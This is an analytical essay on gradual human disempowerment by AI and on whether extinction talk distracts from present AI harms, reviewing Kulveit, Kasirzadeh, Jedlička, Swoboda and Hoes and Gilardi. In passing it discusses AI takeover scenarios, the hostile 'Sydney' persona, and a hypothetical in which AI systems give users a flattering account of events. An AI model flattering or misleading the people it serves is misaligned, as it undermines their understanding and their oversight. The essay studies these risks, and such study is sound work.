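Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

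Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials pushed rulers to give their subjects schools, rights and a say in government. Political scientists have studied the reverse case in *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also depend less on its citizens. If it replaced soldiers and police officers with machines that follow orders, it could also lose an old restraint on its use of force, since people sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

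*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, adds a reason officials might give up control themselves. When software can allocate public money in seconds, human deliberation starts to look like a wasteful delay, and an agency that wants to be efficient will cut it.

A healthy institution might not be able to rescue a failing one. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. But this would give the state more power over citizens, who would rely on it for income. It would also have less reason to listen to them, because it would no longer depend on them. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to discourage politicians and voters from intervening, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

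In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post, Kulveit complains that people keep answering worries about one part of society by relying on another. They say that the state will redistribute if the economy is the worry, that democratic culture will restrain the state, and that an economic or political fix will take care of culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but AI makes people less necessary in all three areas at once.

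### What the argument assumes

The argument needs at least four assumptions:

- AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including whatever new jobs appear.
- Institutions serve people largely because they need them, and habit, law and conscience can't do the job alone.
- Competition punishes companies and countries that hold back, and they fail to agree on limits.
- By the time people notice what they have lost, they are too weak to get it back.

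AI progress has made the first assumption easier to believe than it was in January 2025, at least for work done on a computer. The second seems the most open to dispute. Norway has relied partly on oil income for half a century and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments treat them rather well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, and that nobody knows how long votes stay powerful when voters have nothing else to bargain with. Past cases can't settle this, because every state so far has needed a large number of people.

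None of the four assumptions requires a misaligned AI system. Suppose a bank's AI cuts costs, a film studio's AI keeps viewers watching and a ministry's AI catches more tax fraud, all as their owners asked. The banks, studios and ministries still come to need fewer people, so ordinary people lose influence, though nobody intended it. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, the cause of this loss is structural.

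Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that technical alignment is not enough, because an AI system that faithfully serves an institution helps people only as far as the institution does. Better alignment might even speed up the process, since managers will hand more decisions to software they trust.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today, living on investments or a basic income, but most economic activity and most decisions do not involve them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains that feed them. Only absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider relative disempowerment an existential catastrophe if it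 is permanent, since humanity would have lost the power to choose its future.

### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that people in these scenarios are too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He argues that the only feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

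Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines politics splitting between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people who have lost their livelihoods to it.

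He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Countries would probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways.

Jedlička's own proposal is the *social singularity*, a break in social life that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. Fear of the outcome might then prevent it. In the toy model, alarmed citizens would raise the repair rate. If they raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, a society taking 9.6 points of new damage a year would settle at 20 points of damage instead of 40, and would again withstand a shock of up to 60 points.

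The criticism is fair but slightly overstated in Kasirzadeh's case. Her diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and one of her open questions is when stabilising feedback stops being strong enough. However, neither scenario includes much about unions, political parties or revolts, and it is hard to believe that none of them would matter if 40% of jobs vanished.

Resistance might also fail. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Writers had leverage in the Hollywood strike because studios needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove that need, so workers would have to win lasting protections while employers still depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a better-armed state with AI surveillance could stop unrest before it spread.

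Differences between countries would protect people in the cautious ones only if those countries could withstand pressure from less cautious ones. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the strongest economies belong to the states whose citizens have the least power. The disagreement here is mostly about how hard countries will compete and whether they can agree on limits, and sociology alone can't settle those questions.

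Jedlička argues that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios describe, and that several of them are violent. He allows that events could follow those scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

### Would it be existential?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that past civilisations were far less connected. In 2020, COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, and a failure of power or financial systems might spread as widely. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but the world economy began growing again within about a year, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be permanent.

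*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives the most detailed objection to gradual disempowerment, taking the economy, culture and the state in turn. It argues that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own shares, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners, who are human and can have AI systems invest for them. People with money remain the audience for culture, so they can reward what is good for them. It is also hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose power if they have truthful, superintelligent advisers warning them about it.

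On this view, the process would leave a small elite in charge of everyone else. The post's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

The post also offers a remedy for dependence on the state. A government could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, which wouldn't depend on the government deciding each year to redistribute.

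Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A person who owns assets on paper may also have little say in how they are used. He gave the example of Britain, which collects taxes in the king's name although the king no longer decides how to spend the money. Similarly, leaders often serve the institutions they are supposed to run. A government's AI would probably be loyal to the government as an organisation, and if it were loyal to the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship.

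On culture, Kulveit argued that wealth doesn't protect people from bad ideas. For example, anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with hardly any money can influence what Elon Musk thinks.

Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. If that is the right comparison, AI systems would have to take power by force or threaten to, which is the familiar takeover scenario. The commenter granted that some aristocrats gave up power because writers from lower social classes had persuaded them, which is closer to the cultural effects that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

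The capital argument seems strong for people who own a lot of capital, but much weaker for the majority, who own little. So even if large owners keep their power, most people could still lose theirs. Whether permanent rule by a small elite would be an existential catastrophe depends on how one reads "a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects". Billions of people permanently losing any say in their future would fit that definition well. But the rulers would be human, and their heirs might share power again, so the loss might not be permanent.

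The notes also suggest that work on the problem can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and they will have powerful AI to help. Kulveit's follow-up post replies that companies or governments will build that AI, and that weaker systems will already have changed those institutions by then, so individual citizens shouldn't expect the AI to be loyal to them. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt. People can correct their institutions only if they can still recognise that something is wrong, and a society whose public knowledge has already declined may not be able to recognise it.

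The notes are somewhat more favorable to the theory at the end than at the start. They describe a scenario in which AI systems serve their users imperfectly and give them a flattering account of what is going on, but don't seek power. Companies and countries use the systems anyway to compete, and come to believe whatever justifies doing so. The notes describe this scenario as coherent but not very likely.

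### Early evidence

The theory predicts that labour's share of income will fall. In the United States it has been falling since about 2000, so the 60% share that Kulveit and colleagues cite has been less steady than they suggest. The decline doesn't by itself show an effect of AI, because it began long before companies used chatbots, and economists have attributed it to foreign competition, weaker unions, the growing power of large companies and older kinds of automation.

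AI could lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Suppose workers earn $50 and owners of capital earn $50. If an investment boom raises profits to $52 and wages don't change, labour's share drops from 50% to 49%, though nobody has lost a job or any income. Chip makers and cloud companies have had a boom of this kind.

The fall in labour's share is consistent with the theory, but also with several more ordinary explanations. To connect the fall to the theory, researchers would need to show that labour's share is dropping fastest where employers have given the most work to AI, and that displaced workers aren't finding other work at similar pay. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, which would help.

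There is even less evidence about culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to turn to AI for company because it can offer endless patience and affection. Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children spent time at home with robots that couldn't speak. Within days the children had bonded strongly with the robots, and the robots gave them a sense of security when they were separated from their mothers.

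So people, or at least children, may readily accept a machine's company, but this is far from showing that machines will change what a society values. Jedlička notes that there is no conclusive evidence yet on whether AI companions replace human ones in the long run.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens over years if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and keep many of them company. Sharma and colleagues found signs of individual disempowerment in single conversations with Claude, but those signs can't show what the effects over years would be either.

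### What it would mean for the two fields

If either theory is right, some research on societal impact is also research on existential risk. An economist who measures whether displaced workers find new jobs would be testing the first assumption of gradual disempowerment, and a political scientist who studies how oil states treat their citizens would be testing the second. Kulveit and colleagues want indicators of how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for citizens to understand, which is mostly work for social scientists.

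If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI safety would also have to include questions about who holds power legitimately, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini left outside even their broad conception of the field. A safety field that ignored those questions could succeed at every technical task and still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

AI safety researchers have begun to accept, at least in their papers, that ordinary societal effects can add up to a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks and points out that researchers often neglect second-order effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. But the capability tests that leading AI companies typically run cover only three of the six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Testing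 a single model before release can show whether it helps with a bioweapon, but not whether a government will still need its citizens in twenty years.

Kasirzadeh therefore proposes central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, somewhat like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a network of oversight bodies for accumulative ones. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect these measures to help only temporarily, because companies will work harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them.

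Neither theory treats every societal harm as existential, and Kasirzadeh says so explicitly. Under both, the important question is whether a harm makes later harms harder to correct. A photo app that works badly on dark skin is unjust, and its makers should fix it, but people can still complain, sue or switch to another app. A government that uses AI to watch journalists or decide court cases in secret may be weakening people's ability to correct its other mistakes.

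## What is the argument that one concern crowds out the other?

The *distraction argument* is the claim that talk of human extinction draws attention and resources away from the harms AI is already causing. Some AI safety advocates make the reverse complaint, that work on catastrophic risk suffers when "AI safety" comes to mean every social effect of AI. Both arguments assume that the two concerns compete for something limited, such as press coverage or lawmakers' time. That may be true only in some places, and both sides have mostly asserted it without measuring it.

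### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely spell out the distraction argument in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Some resource is limited, such as attention, money, researchers' time or room in a legislature's calendar.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a growing part of it.
3. As a result, present harms get less than they otherwise would.
4. That loss is worse than anything the talk of extinction achieves.

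Suppose a newspaper has one technology reporter. If she spends a week on a story about rogue superintelligence, she can't spend it on software that landlords use to reject tenants. But if her story attracts so many readers that the editor hires a second reporter, the software may get more coverage than before, in which case the third premise fails.

People can check the first three premises, but not the fourth, without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible will consider any lost attention a waste, while someone who thinks it fairly likely may accept a large loss.

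### Two statements and an editorial

Crawford had made a version of the argument in 2016, but it reached a much wider public in 2023. That March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and whether machines should flood the media with propaganda or automate away all the jobs. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

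The first work in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper critical of large language models. Four of its authors disowned the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They named harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wrote that it was dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

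Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which is a little unfair. The signatories wanted watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. But they mostly described these problems as future ones, and they didn't mention the workers who filter disturbing chatbot outputs or the artists whose work companies had used.

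On 30 May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a second statement, one sentence long. Its signatories called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). This time the signatories did not mention jobs, propaganda or any other present harm.

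*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, asked why the signatories had focused on extinction from AI when a pandemic was still going on and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It added that industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they believed their current or next systems might kill everyone.

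In June, *Nature* also published an editorial, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main objections in it. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings in investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. This second objection is about who gets heard, so it could hold even if total attention to present harms never fell.

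### Can't people worry about both?

In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Price and Connelly, who had both led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, found it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Like Kasirzadeh, they think present harms, such as addictive algorithms, can make a society more vulnerable to other threats.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, offers the best answer to those who deny that one concern crowds out the other. Richards and colleagues could say that one person can hold two worries, but institutions have to choose. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders must choose what to fund. People also take cues from each other about what deserves notice, so public attention tends to gather on one thing. On this view, calling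 something a global priority means putting it ahead of other things.

Richards and colleagues compare the risk of extinction from AI to the risk from asteroids. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, and such strikes have happened before, yet governments spend little on preventing one because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing. Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction from AI to stop, and they expect some of it to bring immediate benefits, but they deny that the risk ranks with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

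They also describe how the rules themselves could bring the two concerns into conflict. A government that feared a runaway system might forbid companies to publish their models openly. It would then be harder for outsiders to inspect those models for bias and for smaller firms to compete with the largest ones. Efforts to address present harms would suffer even if lawmakers had unlimited time. This seems a stronger point than the one about scarcity because it links a specific rule to specific harms.

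On the fourth premise, Richards and colleagues object to what they call an AI version of Pascal's wager. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, then even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and debate is over. This is a fair objection to infinite costs, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't need them. About eight billion people are alive. Multiplying that number by the probability of extinction gives the expected deaths:

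| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

Price and Connelly suggest one in ten million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk. If the risk of extinction were that low, the expected number of deaths would be about the same as in a few airliner crashes, and a critic could reasonably put present harms first. That would be much harder to defend if the risk were one in a thousand. Even then, the fourth premise depends on how much of the risk the extra attention would remove, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

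Price and Connelly think people who want to dismiss the risk carry the burden of proof, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They compare *Nature*'s editors to the managers who overruled their engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. They admit the comparison is loose, since those engineers had designed the part that failed, while no one has yet built the machine that safety researchers fear.

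### The argument in 2026

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton called this "not unreasonable" on British television. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were urging slower AI development.

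Critics answered much as they had in 2023. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, counted polluting data centres and AI weapons among the present harms.

Lennard found the timing of the warnings suspicious because they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But a mass movement against present harms would be unlikely to grow if years of talk about extinction had crowded out attention to them. Lennard could reply that the executives may have been trying to stop this movement, but if so, their attempt to distract people had not yet worked.

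The management professor Ethan Mollick makes a milder version of the argument. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he fears that nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he wants more discussion of AI's benefits, such as tutoring and better health care, which most versions of the argument leave out. His argument is compatible with the danger being real, because it claims only that extinction gets too large a share of the attention.

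### Do companies promote the fear?

Many critics also accuse AI companies of spreading fear of extinction out of self-interest. The fear might attract investors who want a stake in a product powerful enough to end the world. Lawmakers who are busy with future machines may ask fewer questions about the products on sale now. And if the fear leads to expensive safety rules, large companies can afford to follow them while small rivals can't.

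Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is probably the best-known person to make the charge. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. Duran interviewed her a month later in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026) and asked whether the whole apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

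Even if the charge is true, it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A locksmith profits from warning people about burglars, but there may still be burglars. Lennard accepts something like this and says it doesn't matter what the executives believe, because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way.

There is also a good deal of evidence that doesn't fit the charge. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and many signatories of the extinction statement were academics with no AI company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries usually play down the risks of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They mention a 2024 complaint to American regulators in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell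 during the September warnings.

People in the industry have also argued the other side. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay that called existential risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the futuristic predictions. If a profit motive could explain both messages, it isn't evidence of which one is right.

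One part of Gebru's accusation can be tested without guessing at motives. If she is right, we would expect the companies that warn most strongly about extinction to also lobby against liability for the products they sell today.

### The reverse argument

The reverse argument starts with the term "AI safety". In early 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) described how the term had come to cover everything from human extinction to the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated pictures. The new American AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

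Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake. He wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AI systems grant loans fairly, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made the point more mildly: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

Their worry has the same structure as the distraction argument. Suppose a government institute has 30 specialists working on biological weapons and 30 on loss of control. If its mandate grows to ten topics and its budget stays the same, each topic gets six. Officials could still say they were paying for AI safety, and few outsiders would notice that work on catastrophes had shrunk by four fifths. A vaguer word such as "impact" could make this even easier, since an institute or conference devoted to AI's impact need not deal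 with catastrophes at all.

Albergotti agrees with the critics of the broad term and compares the problem to workplace safety. The American agency that protects workers from physical injury doesn't also have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or cut carbon emissions. This is a good argument for dividing the work, but dividing it protects both concerns only if someone funds both parts. The United States has a separate commission for discrimination at work. If a government limited its safety institute to catastrophes and set up nothing for bias, Gebru's side would have good reason to complain.

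A broad definition of AI safety may also make catastrophic risk a partisan issue. Albergotti reports that an attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting feared conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". Shortly before, Google's image generator had drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and safety advocates worried that such incidents would discredit their whole movement.

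*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes something close to crowding out. It says the Trump administration and technology interests have tied AI safety to "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about extinction, but have also used the label to dismiss concerns about unemployment, so both sides lost. The post expresses uncertainty about how well the tactic has worked.

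The same post differs from Yudkowsky on who broadened the term "AI safety". He guessed that researchers on bias were doing it "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". According to the post, people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 and broadened it themselves, to cover things like self-driving cars that don't crash, because this made their field look respectable. When the term became too vague, some of them coined "AI existential safety" to replace it.

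Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, denies that anyone has stretched the term. She told Albergotti that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad, and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023. She also thinks work on issues such as children's mental health and fraud against older people has support in both parties, so a broad definition need not be a political burden. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also prefer a broad definition.

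Nelson's history and Yudkowsky's guess matter less than what happens to budgets and staff. An institute can keep a broad definition and still set aside a fixed sum for catastrophic risk, and if it does, the reverse argument is much weaker.

### Checking each link

Swoboda and colleagues have examined the distraction argument most carefully. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they aren't neutral, but their reasoning is easy to follow. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, and for each they ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

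Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT, a striking new product released in late 2022, could easily have caused both the investment and the fear. More money might also pay for work on present harms.

The second alleged effect is that executives dominate policy discussions. They do, but Swoboda and colleagues think this has more to do with executives' wealth and power than with talk of extinction. They find little evidence of the third alleged effect, that companies steer debate towards the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced inaccurate pictures, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the pictures unacceptable.

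The fourth alleged effect is that politicians legislate for future systems and neglect present ones. But in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning insults and stereotypes out of a model's training data may reduce bias without helping to prevent an AI takeover, so a company with one data team would have to choose which problem to work on.

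The weakest evidence against crowding out is that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. A concern is crowded out if it gets less attention than it otherwise would have, which can happen even while interest in it grows. One governor's decisions in one year don't prove much about governments either.

Many people who worry about extinction go further and say that the two concerns are complements. Someone who learns one reason to distrust a technology is usually more open to others. Work on one problem may also help with the other. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems may help with extinction risk too. Even in 2023 the two camps wanted some of the same laws. The pause letter's signatories and its *Stochastic Parrots* critics both asked for ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and both wanted companies held responsible for the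 harm their systems do.

Incidents with autonomous agents in 2026 have also weakened the claim that loss of control is only a future problem. But the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan, interviewed about these incidents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), still thinks the doomers are wrong.

### Shares and amounts

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the share of attention an issue gets with the amount. Mollick's claim that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" is about the share. But people who suffer from present harms need a sufficient amount, such as enough reporters to expose a faulty benefits system or enough inspectors to fix it.

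Imagine that newspapers publish 100 stories about AI in a year and 80% of them concern present harms. Later that share falls to 50%. These made-up figures show how much depends on the total:

| | All AI stories | Share on present harms | Stories on present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Later, if the total stays the same | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Later, if the total grows a little | 160 | 50% | 80 |
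| Later, if the total triples | 300 | 50% | 150 |

In the last row, present harms no longer dominate coverage, but the number of stories about them has risen by 70. That number rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. Here the share shrinks by a factor of 1.6 (0.8/0.5), so present harms get more coverage than before if the total grows by more than 60%.

However, talk of extinction could have crowded out stories on present harms even though their number rose from 80 to 150. Perhaps ChatGPT had made people so curious about AI that newspapers would have run 200 such stories if nobody had mentioned extinction. In that case, talk of extinction displaced 50 of them. Or perhaps newspapers would have run only 120, and alarm about extinction led to 30 more. To tell which happened, researchers need to estimate how many stories would have run without talk of extinction,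 and they can't do that from shares or amounts alone.

Some resources can't grow much. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliament may have time for only one large AI bill in a session. A smaller share of these resources means a smaller amount, so crowding out is more likely with them than with the total number of articles, papers or grants.

### What evidence would show crowding out?

The clearest evidence on whether one concern crowds out the other among the public comes from experiments. Researchers can show news about extinction to randomly chosen people and something else to others, then ask both groups how much they worry about bias or lost jobs. If the first group worried less about these present harms, that would be crowding out. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run an experiment of this kind. Testing the reverse would take a separate experiment, in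 which people read about bias and then say how much they worry about extinction. Saying that you are worried also takes little effort, so it would be more convincing to see how people divide a limited budget, such as ten dollars between two charities.

The surge of alarm in September 2026 might be a rough natural experiment in press coverage. Coxon's resignation was sudden, so researchers could compare coverage of jobs, bias and data centres in the weeks before and after it, and between countries where the story did and did not get wide coverage. They would have to allow for the campaign against data centres, which was growing anyway.

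Tracking researchers' moves between fields would be more useful than counting papers, which would show only how much each field publishes and its share of the total. Fairness research would have lost something if many computer scientists left it for alignment and nobody replaced them, but very little if alignment drew mostly on physicists and mathematicians who would never have studied fairness. The same question applies in reverse to safety researchers who move into work on AI's social effects.

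Whether a funder's support for one field crowds out the other depends mainly on where the money would have gone otherwise. A foundation that cuts its civil rights grants to pay for alignment research has crowded out civil rights work, but a donor who funds alignment instead of malaria nets has taken nothing from AI ethics. Total spending on each field doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers would have to look at individual funders' budgets over several years.

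Governments may be the most important case, since legislative time is scarce and lawmakers often trade one demand for another. Good evidence of crowding out would be a bill against biased hiring software that stalled because the committee spent its session on catastrophic risk, or a negotiation in which companies accepted tests for biological weapons in return for weaker privacy rules. Researchers could also compare similar American states to see whether those that took up a law on catastrophic risk went on to pass fewer protections against present harms than those that did not. They should also look at enforcement, because a law against discrimination does little good if the agency responsible has moved its staff to other work.

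## Does hearing about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Hearing about extinction doesn't seem to make people care much less about present harms, at least in the short run. The best evidence comes from three experiments in 2024 with about 10,800 people. News about extinction made readers take that risk more seriously, but it had no consistent effect on how they rated harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In one experiment, though, there were signs that the news distracted people from present harms. Researchers have barely studied whether hearing about present harms makes people worry less about extinction.

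### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on ordinary readers. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about the harms AI causes today, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing.

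Each item was a headline with its opening lines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in the tone or political slant of the writing. Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI in up to three ways:

- *capability*: how likely AI is to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it;
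- *likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within ten years;
- *impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Talk of extinction could affect how likely people think present harms are differently from how serious they think those harms are. Someone might still believe that biased hiring software is common, but come to see it as a small matter next to the end of the world. Hoes and Gilardi realised after their first study that the capability question mixed likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two in the second. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

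| Study | Date | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, impact |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | All three |

The next table gives the average effect of reading about extinction. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four significant results by chance.

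| What people rated | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction had a modest effect on people's views of extinction. The average rise was 0.28 points, as if a little over a quarter of readers had moved up by one point and the rest hadn't moved. Views of present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

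The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the impact rating in Study 2. This result looked solid before the correction, which raised its p-value to 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. It is also what we would expect if extinction makes other problems look small. But the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it, and a calculation from that study's published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. A plain average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small distraction effect if it is real.

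It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated only one present harm, while those in Study 3 rated several. Perhaps a single harm seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat denial in their title.

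In Study 3, every group considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal impact ratings are strange if taken literally, since extinction would also mean that everyone lost their job. People may rate anything very bad near the top of the scale, or they may not have pictured extinction at all. The ratings are probably a better measure of how alarming a topic feels than of how people would weigh one harm against another.

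### What the design can't show

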